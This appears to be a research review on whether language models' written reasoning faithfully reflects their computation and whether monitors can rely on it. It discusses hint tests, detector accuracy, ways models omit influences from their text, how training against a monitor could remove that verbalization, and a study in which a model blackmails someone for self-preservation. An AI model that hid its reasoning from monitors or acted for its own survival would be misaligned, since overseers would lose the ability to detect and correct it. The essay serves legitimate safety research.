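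METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. It found only three where the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue, and it suspects these may be labelling errors. The texts showed the calculation but did not reliably mention the clue, even when it was complex. A reader might see the model add 4 to 11 without learning that the numbers came from someone else's email.

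METR then tested whether a monitor, OpenAI's o3, could tell from the reasoning whether a model had used a clue. METR gave it the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. The monitor correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It averaged 99% even on the trivial clues, which the reasoning often did not mention. Reasoning that reaches the right answer to a very hard problem without solving it presumably looks suspicious even when it doesn't mention a clue. Prompts designed to make the models obscure their reasoning did not change the result for hard clues.

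These are strong results, but if misconduct were rare, most of the monitor's flags would be false alarms. If one run in a thousand used a forbidden clue, the monitor would catch about 99 of the 100 such runs in 100,000, and wrongly flag about 3,800 others. The real error rate could be worse, because the runs that didn't use a clue also came from different prompts and from problems the model could solve. METR acknowledges this and adds that the odd prompts probably made detection easier. It also tried to elicit concealment only by prompting, so the study doesn't show what a model could do after training that rewarded it for hiding its steps.

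*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) found a similar pattern in 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A simple hint gave the answer directly. A complex one might say that the answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4, counting from A = 0. If X is 23 and D is 3, the remainder is 2, so the answer is C. With simple hints, every model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it would have chosen that answer without a hint. The increase was 3 percentage points for the least affected models and 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points. Outsiders see only summaries of GPT-5.5's and Opus 4.8's reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the hint.

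Dhoot points out that the increase for complex hints may be small because the models were unable to follow these hints silently, or because they were less inclined to follow a hint they had to work out. A further test measured how much each model needed writing to decode various hints. Some needed it very little. Opus 4.8, unlike most of the others, could find the remainder of a product such as 381 × 350 without writing any steps. Yet on every task, each model mentioned the hints it followed at least 70% of the time, even where it could have decoded them silently. Dhoot concludes that the models often mention such hints out of habit, perhaps because of their training, and that training a model against a monitor could remove the habit.

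METR's results also don't cover influences that don't require step-by-step reasoning. METR expects written reasoning to be an unreliable guide to whether a model took an applicant's race or sex into account when reviewing a CV, or behaved slightly differently because it recognized a test. Anthropic reports the second problem in Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model whose reasoning about being graded is "not always verbalized". Either influence can operate within a single forward pass, and either can change what an agent does over a long task.

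## Written reasoning as working state, and which steps matter

The models METR tested could use its hardest clues only by writing out the steps, but the text they wrote did not reliably mention the clue. Written reasoning can therefore be essential to an answer and still leave out where the answer came from. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation by treating written reasoning as state, meaning information that one step of a process stores for the next. That information can be enough for the next step without including how it was obtained.

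### The whiteboard and the Catalan numbers

Levy and colleagues compare a language model writing out its reasoning to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, her memory resets to what it was when she entered the room. In each interval, which stands for a forward pass, she can read the board and add one word, which stands for a token. She has to write down intermediate results to make progress, but she may do several calculations in her head and write only the last result. She may also use abbreviations that a visitor would misread.

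The argument has four steps:

1. Only the tokens persist from one forward pass to the next.
2. The tokens must therefore give the next pass everything it needs to continue.
3. To do that, they need not describe how the model arrived at them.
4. Nor do they have to mean to the model what they mean to a human reader.

Levy and colleagues write the process as a growing sequence:

$$S_0 = \text{the user's input}, \qquad S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

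Here $S_k$ is the sequence after $k$ passes, $M$ is the model (including the random choice of a token), and $\oplus$ appends the new token. The next pass receives only $S_k$ and stored activations that the model could recompute from $S_k$.

This makes the second step weaker than it looks. The person at the whiteboard loses every thought she didn't write down, but a model in effect repeats its earlier passes over the same tokens. A result it computed but never wrote can therefore still reach the higher layers of later passes. The model has to be able to rebuild what the next pass needs from the tokens, but the tokens don't have to state it.

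For the third and fourth steps, Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A simple program can compute each number from all the earlier ones by multiplying the first by the last, the second by the second-to-last and so on, and adding the results:

$$42 = (1 \times 14) + (1 \times 5) + (2 \times 2) + (5 \times 1) + (14 \times 1)$$

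The program appends each new number to the list and uses the whole list to compute the next. It can't reach 42 without the list, but few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of 42. Another program could write the same list but get 42 by tripling 14, because a shorter rule for these numbers multiplies by 3 at that step. A third could compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second, so its list would be 1, 5, 42.

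Now suppose the program adds 10 to every number before writing it down, and subtracts 10 from every number when it reads the list. The list becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program still works, and at the end it subtracts 10 from 52 and reports 42. A reader who doesn't know about the added 10 would misread every entry. Levy and colleagues suggest that when a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the words might similarly encode something unrelated to reconsidering.

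The argument from state shows that a text can be useful to a model without being faithful. Levy and colleagues also hold that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation, citing experiments such as the hint tests. The argument from state can't establish this second claim. In the ordinary Catalan list, every number is what it appears to be and the program used all of them, so the list is accurate even though it leaves out the method. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model's reasoning is more like this list or the one with 10 added.

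### Why words probably keep their ordinary meaning

There is good reason to expect a model's written steps to keep their ordinary meaning, because models learned to predict human writing, in which "the sum is 30" usually comes before text that treats the sum as 30. A model that wrote 40 to mean 30 would have to learn that code and decode it on every later pass, contrary to the patterns it learned from human writing. Levy and colleagues raise the possibility that the steps keep their ordinary meaning but leave it open.

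*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) provides some evidence that the ordinary meaning of a model's written reasoning affects what the model does next. The researchers took correct reasoning from nine open-weight models, altered it at one of five points, and let the same model continue. One problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 placed in front, equals 12 less than nine times the original number. When the researchers replaced a step with a Wikipedia passage about slavery and the US Constitution, the model wrote that the passage was about the Civil War and returned to the problem. When they inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, the model rejected it. In both cases, the model responded to what the inserted words mean in English, though its reasoning could also carry a hidden code.

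Paraphrasing is a more direct test for a code, because it keeps the meaning and should destroy anything encoded in the wording. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that it made almost no difference to accuracy in a model that predates reasoning models. In reasoning models, von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered accuracy the most consistently of the seven edits they tested, though accuracy generally stayed high. Paraphrasing also shortened the reasoning of seven of the nine models, by 22% to 62%.

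Von Recum and colleagues suggest that this happened because the paraphrases removed hesitations such as "wait" and "let me check", which is a simpler explanation than hidden information. About 15% of sentences in the original reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrases. The models continued in the paraphrases' confident style and seem to have checked their work less as a result. Adding "Wait" after an edit helped models recover. It helped most when the edit had replaced an early step with the start of unrelated reasoning, where it raised the recovery rate on logic problems by 20.5 percentage points. If von Recum and colleagues are right, "wait" prompts a model to check its work, roughly as it does for a person.

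The words in a model's written reasoning may not keep their ordinary meanings. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer does nothing to preserve those meanings if something else works better, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero had already started mixing two languages in its reasoning.

### Editing the text and watching the answer

To test whether a model's answer causally depends on its written reasoning, researchers alter the text and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic used a chat model whose reasoning averaged only four sentences. In one test they cut the text off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another they inserted a mistake and let the model continue. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning. The model then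 calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The model's dependence on its written reasoning varied by task. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. On most tasks, the largest model depended on its text less than a medium-sized one did. Lanham and colleagues stress that they had no independent knowledge of the model's real process to compare with the text.

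Later researchers have sometimes used such tests as a direct measure of faithfulness. In one test that Zaman and Srivastava use, the researcher replaces the whole text with three dots and counts the original as faithful if the answer changes. This measures only causal dependence. The scheduling agent that left out the director's note could pass the test, because its answer did depend on what it wrote.

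An answer that stays the same after the reasoning is edited is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the text or may have recovered by writing more. The models that von Recum and colleagues tested usually reached the right answer after every kind of edit, but they often wrote more to get there. Inserted Wikipedia passages made QwQ-32B's reasoning 167% longer on average. The researchers had also chosen problems that every model could solve, so recovery was usually possible.

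Studies that rely on handwritten edits may also underestimate how much the written reasoning matters, because a model tends to ignore or override sentences it would never have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Thought Branches* with a fictional scenario in which a model can protect itself by threatening to expose a man's affair. They inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns into the model's reasoning. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from elsewhere had little effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail. They then had the model write many possible next sentences and kept those that expressed the same concerns. These had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail altogether.

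Removing a sentence is also difficult, because the model may express the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the rest of the text. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four removals, and the outcomes were almost the same without them. Sentences that laid out the plan to blackmail mattered more. A monitor reading this reasoning would find a clearly stated motive, even though stating it had almost no effect on the decision. Because the experiment tests only the written statement, the model could still have a tendency towards self-preservation that influences its choice whether or not it writes it down.

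The same method helps to explain the hint experiments. Macar and colleagues collected 40 texts in which a small model followed a professor's wrong hint without mentioning it. They pasted longer and longer portions of each text under the same question, with the hint removed, and sampled 100 continuations of each portion. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, with no single decisive sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint, which fits Cornish and Rogers's finding that R1 double-checked less after a developer's note. An unmentioned hint can thus act through many small choices in the text, such as which fact to recall and whether to check it.

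### Which steps matter

Resampling can also show which sentences an answer depends on. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 pieces of reasoning by a small model about ten difficult mathematics problems. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They compared the final answers, using only replacements that differed in meaning from the original. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered earlier work had the largest effects, and Bogdan and colleagues call these thought anchors. Calculations mattered less, probably because an earlier plan had already made them likely.

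In one example, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by reasoning that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal instead. Many sentences later, this gave 419,430 and then the correct answer. When Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue from sentence 13, its chance of being right rose sharply. Forcing it to answer immediately did not reveal the importance of that sentence, because the model had not yet done the arithmetic.

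Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ask whether a reader could identify the important steps from the text alone. They measure a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the probability that the model reaches the same final answer as the original run when it continues from the text so far. $Q(s,a)$ is that probability after step $a$ is added. To estimate both, they sampled 50 continuations at every step. Fifty are too few to detect a small change between neighbouring steps, so they pooled the samples within each stretch of steps where the probability stayed level. They called a step consequential if they could be 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

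In one geometry solution, the model wrote two steps that both look like routine self-checks. In one, it wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This did not change the probability of the final answer. In the other, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This exposed a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

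Only 1.8% of steps were consequential for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, with its thinking mode off, and the share was lower with it on. Du and colleagues gave language-model judges the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and asked how much that step had changed the outcome. The best judge scored 0.065 on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.02 and measurement noise would limit even a perfect judge to about 0.6.

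Training helped mainly with responses that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong responses, but only 8% to 16% were in correct ones. The higher figure may overstate the models' ability to identify consequential steps, because wrong responses often had one at the end, where the model stated its answer, and such steps are easy to spot.

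These results suggest that reading a long solution is a poor way to identify the step that decided its outcome. They don't show that the text misdescribes the steps. A step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the text doesn't include.

Nor does a low advantage mean that the model could have done without the step. Suppose a model writes a certain step in 95% of its attempts and then gets its usual answer 90% of the time, but gets it only 30% of the time when it writes something else. Before the step, the probability is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87, so the advantage is only 0.03 and the step doesn't count as consequential. Yet replacing the step would cost 60 percentage points. Du and colleagues derive the general relation, in which $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes the step:

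$$\text{effect of replacing the step} = \frac{A}{1-\pi}$$

In the example, this is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6. They accept that a logically necessary step can have zero advantage, and consider this correct for their purpose because such a step does not help predict the outcome.

### A predictable answer may still need the text

The same distinction affects one of Du and colleagues' main conclusions. They counted the responses in which the correct answer was likely at every step, starting with the first, where "likely" meant that at least 32 of 50 continuations from that step ended correctly. For Qwen3-1.7B, such responses made up 24% of the total with thinking mode off and 61% with it on. They conclude that thinking helps because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

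A high probability at the first step means that the model will reliably reach the right answer if it keeps writing. It doesn't mean that the model could give the answer without writing, because each continuation from that step still writes out all of the remaining reasoning, which can run to hundreds of steps in thinking mode.

The comparison, however, suggests that the model had not solved the additional problems before its response began. Both figures are for the same model, which writes far more with thinking mode on. If it had already solved those problems before writing, it should presumably have solved them with thinking mode off as well. To find out whether the text was necessary, a researcher would have to stop the model early and ask for its answer, and the base-16 problem shows how different that result can be.

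The 61% is probably also somewhat high. Du and colleagues ran thinking mode on only three sets of problems and excluded responses longer than 600 steps, which left 81% of the responses. The excluded responses probably came from harder problems. But even if none of them had qualified, the share would still have been about 49%, so the increase is real.

Another experiment by Du and colleagues is better evidence that the text did little. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 online posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and asked whether it agreed. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, the model sided with the expert 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses contained a consequential step. The probability of the final answer was often close to 1 from the start.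 This too shows only that the answer was predictable, but a model can adopt an expert's opinion within a single forward pass, so it probably didn't need the reasoning here.

### Writing on after the answer is settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, come closer to testing whether the remaining text is necessary. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions, and tried to predict the final answer from each partial text in three ways:

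- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, predicted the answer.
- The researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model answer at once.
- Another language model, the monitor, read the partial text and reported which answer, if any, the model had reached.

If the probe and the forced answers are right long before the monitor can identify the answer, the model has in effect settled on an answer that its text doesn't yet reveal. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. They measured the gap between the rise in the probe's accuracy and the rise in the monitor's accuracy during the reasoning. A gap near zero means the two rose together.

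| | Easier questions (MMLU) | Harder questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

For R1, the probe could predict the answer from near the start on the easier questions, which mostly require recall. On the harder questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern less clearly. Smaller models also revealed their answers more promptly on the easier questions, probably because they needed the reasoning to reach those answers.

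R1's answer to a question about the term "New World Order" is a typical performative case. The probe predicted the answer with over 90% confidence before R1 had written a word. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Its text made the outcome look more uncertain than it was, although it didn't contain a false answer.

On another question, about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for an older version of the language. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. So the remaining text can matter even after the probe reaches 90% confidence. It can also make the answer worse. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that merely continues after the model first reaches the correct answer from reasoning that then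 leads it to a wrong one.

Expressions of doubt were mostly genuine in Boppana and colleagues' data. On the easier questions, 4.5% of R1's steps contained a reconsideration, a backtrack or a stated realization, compared with only 2.0% when the probe was confident throughout. But these moments didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't use a "wait" to tell when the answer changed.

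The best evidence that much of the text was unnecessary for R1's answers comes from ending the reasoning early. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On the easier questions, this cut 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. Even on the harder questions, stopping at 80% confidence cut half the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

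Models may also decide early how to act. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) applied resampling to a model's choice between refusing a request and complying with it. The reasoning mostly continued in the direction it started. Turning thinking on also did not improve the balance between resisting harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, and that comparison does test whether the reasoning made a difference.

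For agents, the closest evidence comes from Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They trained a probe to predict whether a model would call a tool, and it sometimes succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations to reverse the decision, the model's behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often justified the new choice in its reasoning. If an agent that deletes a file works like this, it may make a sensible case for deletion because it has already chosen to delete. An early prediction wouldn't prove that, since the reasoning might still have been able to change the outcome. An investigator would also need to rerun the agent without the reasoning, or with different reasoning, and see whether it still deleted the file.

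## Comparing the text with what happens inside the network

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed a model's input or its written reasoning and observed what happened to the answer. They can also examine the network's activations to check whether it did what the text describes. There are too many activations to read one by one, so every method simplifies them and may leave out the part that mattered.

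### Probes and attribution graphs

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a basic version of the classifiers that Boppana and colleagues used to predict answers early. It takes one row of activations $h$ and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in the row, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Researchers collect activations from cases where they already know the answer, such as honest and deceptive replies, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ separates the two groups.

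A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. In the scheduling example, the note is in the agent's context, so a probe could probably detect the director's preference for 11:00 even if the agent chose that time for another reason.

Attribution graphs are an attempt to trace how one internal step leads to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. It works roughly as follows:

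1. Train a replacement model that imitates the calculations each layer performs on single rows. It does so with 30 million units called features. Only a few are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas.
2. Run it on one prompt, copying the attention from the original model and adding a correction wherever the two models' numbers differ.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
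4. Remove the weak links, group similar features by hand, and read off the paths from prompt to answer.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. It also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorized shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers need to test it on the original with interventions, which are deliberate changes to the activations while the model runs. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a probe gives, because the output changed as expected from the traced path.

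### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digit. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5, like an entry in a memorized addition table. The model combines the two results to get the correct answer, 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

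The researchers also asked the model for the sum in one word and then how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this prompt contained the same two paths as before, and neither involves carrying. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add as training adjusted its weights until it predicted sums correctly, but learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people write.

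Researchers also tested the last-digit feature in a different setting, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicts the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 with the one for numbers that both end in 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

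In the addition case, the model wrote its explanation after it had answered. Although people often cite the case as evidence against written reasoning, it is better evidence about explanations given afterwards, such as an agent's account of why it deleted a file.

### Reasoning that matched, was made up, or ran backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three cases in which the model wrote its reasoning first. In one, it had to find the square root of 0.64. Its written reasoning took the square root of 64, and the path traced inside the network did the same. When the researchers put different suggested answers in the prompt, the model still calculated 8 every time.

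In another example, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. The model was probably guessing, but the tracing could have missed something.

The last case used the same cosine in a problem that required multiplying it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out a final answer of 4 by hand. The traced path starts from the suggested 4 and divides it by 5 to get 0.8, which the model then writes as the cosine. (The cosine is actually about 0.76.) Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the reasoning led to those instead. The text looks like a calculation that leads to 4, but the model worked backward from the 4 to get the cosine.

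A hint test would have shown only that the suggestion changed the answer, whereas the graph also shows which step the model invented and how it arrived at the number. The graph doesn't show why the model used the suggestion, because the method copies attention from the original model without explaining it. Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear idea of what they were looking for. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published cases from those successes. The three cases show that written reasoning can match the computation and can depart from it, but they don't show how often either happens.

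### Detecting a mismatch automatically

Reading one graph can take a trained person an hour or two, which is too slow for checking many long texts. Shen, Tan and colleagues therefore built a detector called CIE-Scorer, described in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026). It takes as input a question, a piece of Llama-3.1-8B's written reasoning, and that model's activations.

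1. In each sentence, it selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the sentence and what followed.
2. It traces a small attribution graph from those tokens, and a neural network compresses the graph into a row of numbers. This is the "internal" version of the sentence.
3. It averages the activations for the sentence at a middle layer. This is the "external" version.
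4. It links the sentences in each version by their order and similarity, and measures how badly the two resulting networks of sentences match. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it labels the reasoning unfaithful.

The labels come from FaithCoT-Bench, where experts marked pieces of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. They looked mainly for text that justifies an answer already chosen and for steps that don't really connect. Training reduces the distance for reasoning they marked as faithful and increases it for the rest.

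*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called VERITAS. It feeds a question and its written reasoning to a model and records the activations at every layer. It then applies the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The researchers divided each text into five stages. For each layer and stage, they compared faithful and unfaithful answers to the same question and picked the words that best distinguished them. Words associated with faithful reasoning included "text", "provided" and "assess". For a new text, VERITAS measures which of these words appear in the activations, where they appear, and how this changes across layers and stages. A simple classifier uses these measurements to label the reasoning faithful or unfaithful.

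Wang and colleagues used FaithCoT-Bench and BonaFide. The BonaFide labels come from a hint test, in which every text follows a misleading hint and counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint's influence. Because 87.5% of the BonaFide texts are unfaithful, a detector that labelled every text unfaithful would usually be right. The researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%.

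| Texts | Judge, accuracy | CIE-Scorer, accuracy | Judge, balanced | Better of two linear probes, balanced | VERITAS, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 52.9% | 69.0% | 60.6% | 56.1% | 71.9% |
| Common misconceptions | 61.1% | 78.0% | 57.1% | 72.6% | 76.8% |
| Algebra | 73.7% | 77.0% | 67.3% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Biology | 70.2% | 78.0% | 44.4% | 54.5% | 64.1% |
| Planted hints (BonaFide) | Not tested | Not tested | 58.1% | 81.9% | 85.2% |

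The judges are language models that see only the text, and the two studies used different ones. The last three columns are for VERITAS with a small Qwen3 model. CIE-Scorer's results for algebra and biology are uncertain because another table in the paper swaps them.

Both detectors outperformed their text-only judges in every comparison, but this doesn't establish that they detect a mismatch between text and computation. The experts who labelled FaithCoT-Bench relied on signs visible in the text, so a detector trained on their labels learns to reproduce their judgements. It could agree with them perfectly and still miss the director's note, because the scheduling agent's text looks fine without it.

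BonaFide has a better-founded label, but a careful reader can see whether a text acknowledges a hint. The judge's 58.1% therefore more likely reflects a weak judge than information missing from the text. Wang and colleagues used judges with 7 or 8 billion weights and turned off the judges' reasoning mode.

VERITAS has a more basic problem. Ten other models wrote the BonaFide texts, and the model whose activations VERITAS examines only read them afterwards, so its activations can't contain the computation that produced those answers. The same is true of most of the FaithCoT-Bench texts. VERITAS may still be detecting real differences between the texts, but it does so from the activations of a model reading them.

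CIE-Scorer avoids this by using the model that wrote the reasoning. However, its "external" version of a sentence also consists of activations, so it compares two summaries of the network's state and never compares either with the sentence's meaning. A large distance means a text resembles those the experts called unfaithful. Unlike a traced path, the distance doesn't identify a step that the text describes but the network never performed.

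### Translating activations into words

Natural language autoencoders turn activations into ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a row of activations in place of a word and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original row. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared error:

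$$\text{error} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the original row and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 matches the average error of always guessing the average row and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To get readable English, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" after a given text. They then used a penalty to discourage it from moving too far from that style.

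The descriptions have led to useful discoveries. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that result, and an attribution graph supported this. Someone investigating the deleted file would also want an independent method to confirm any reason the descriptions suggested.

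Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions in several ways:

- They tested whether the descriptions contained information that the activations should hold, such as a user's occupation. Results improved during training, though a language model given the original text would also do well on these tests.
- They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the two copies were probably not communicating in a hidden code.
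- They edited a description of the model's plans for a poem, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and related words to match. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.
- They deleted individual claims about the input text. Losing a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than losing a false one, but the pattern was noisy.

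The verbalizer made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate. A reader can catch these mistakes by checking the input. Claims about the model's computation are harder to check, and the deletion experiment did not cover them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls a description about dogs "implausible" rather than false when the text is a baking recipe, because nobody can rule out that the description accurately describes the computation.

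Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. A description might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to reconstruct the activation, the second could be false without affecting the score. Šekrst and Geld see the same problem in written reasoning, which training also doesn't reward for describing the model's computation accurately.

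This objection seems right about the training objective, and the rabbit experiment answers only part of it. The experiment shows that the edited description corresponds to something that affects the poem, but not that the original description correctly described what that something does. Šekrst and Geld raise the same doubt about evidence that Claude privately recognizes tests. Descriptions mentioned a test less often after the researchers made the prompts more realistic, which is consistent with a belief about being tested but also with an activation that only tracks how artificial a prompt looks.

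Newer experiments directly tested whether the descriptions reveal what influenced a model's answer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got that last question wrong, they reran it without the misleading square to find out whether the square had caused the error. A judge then had to determine this from a description of the model's activations at the square. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training. Giving the autoencoder activations from more layers and earlier tokens did not help either, though it improved results on most of their other tests.

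Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods of reading activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In the case of the deleted file, a description of the agent's activations might reveal that they contained a suspicious line from a document. To find out whether that line caused the deletion, the investigator would still have to remove it and run the agent again.

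## How much a model can compute without writing it down

Current methods for reading activations miss much of what a network does, so people who oversee a model depend on how much of its reasoning it writes down. That amount depends partly on the model's architecture, meaning how its layers connect and what passes between them. A standard transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to write something down, and several newer designs raise that limit.

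### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, and only sampled tokens carry information from high layers back to low ones. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning must pass through the text at some point. If a problem needs more sequential steps than one forward pass can perform, the model has to write an intermediate result for later passes to use. The text then serves as the model's working memory, or "state" in Levy and colleagues' sense.

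A forward pass can do an enormous amount of arithmetic, but only a limited number of steps one after another. Suppose 512 people have to add up 1,024 numbers. Each person adds one pair, then half of them add pairs of those results, and after ten rounds they have the total. Now suppose they have to square a number, divide it by a very large number, keep the remainder, and repeat this a thousand times with each new remainder. Each round needs the result of the previous one, so there is no known way for the extra people to help much unless they have the large number's prime factors.

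Korbak and colleagues add that people can understand this written reasoning by default, though that depends on the model's training rather than its architecture. Even when the writing is understandable, a reader might see only the harmless part of the reasoning.

They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think it likely for actions that take planning and concealment, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer. Other harmful actions need little reasoning. An agent that deletes a file because of a misleading line in a document may need only a few sequential steps, which can fit in one forward pass. The architecture then doesn't force the agent to write down its reasons, and an investigator has to hope that it tends to do so anyway.

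### Counting the steps in a forward pass

Counting layers only roughly measures how much a model can do in one pass, because a layer does different things in different designs. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count elementary operations instead in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations without a step a person can read. An operation can combine two numbers, as addition and multiplication do, or apply a simple function to one number.

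Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. All the units in a layer work at the same time, so only the longest chain counts:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero. That makes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies the four incoming numbers by weights, all at once (1 step). It adds the four products, which takes 2 steps because it can add two pairs together and then add the two sums. It then replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). That makes 4.
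- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

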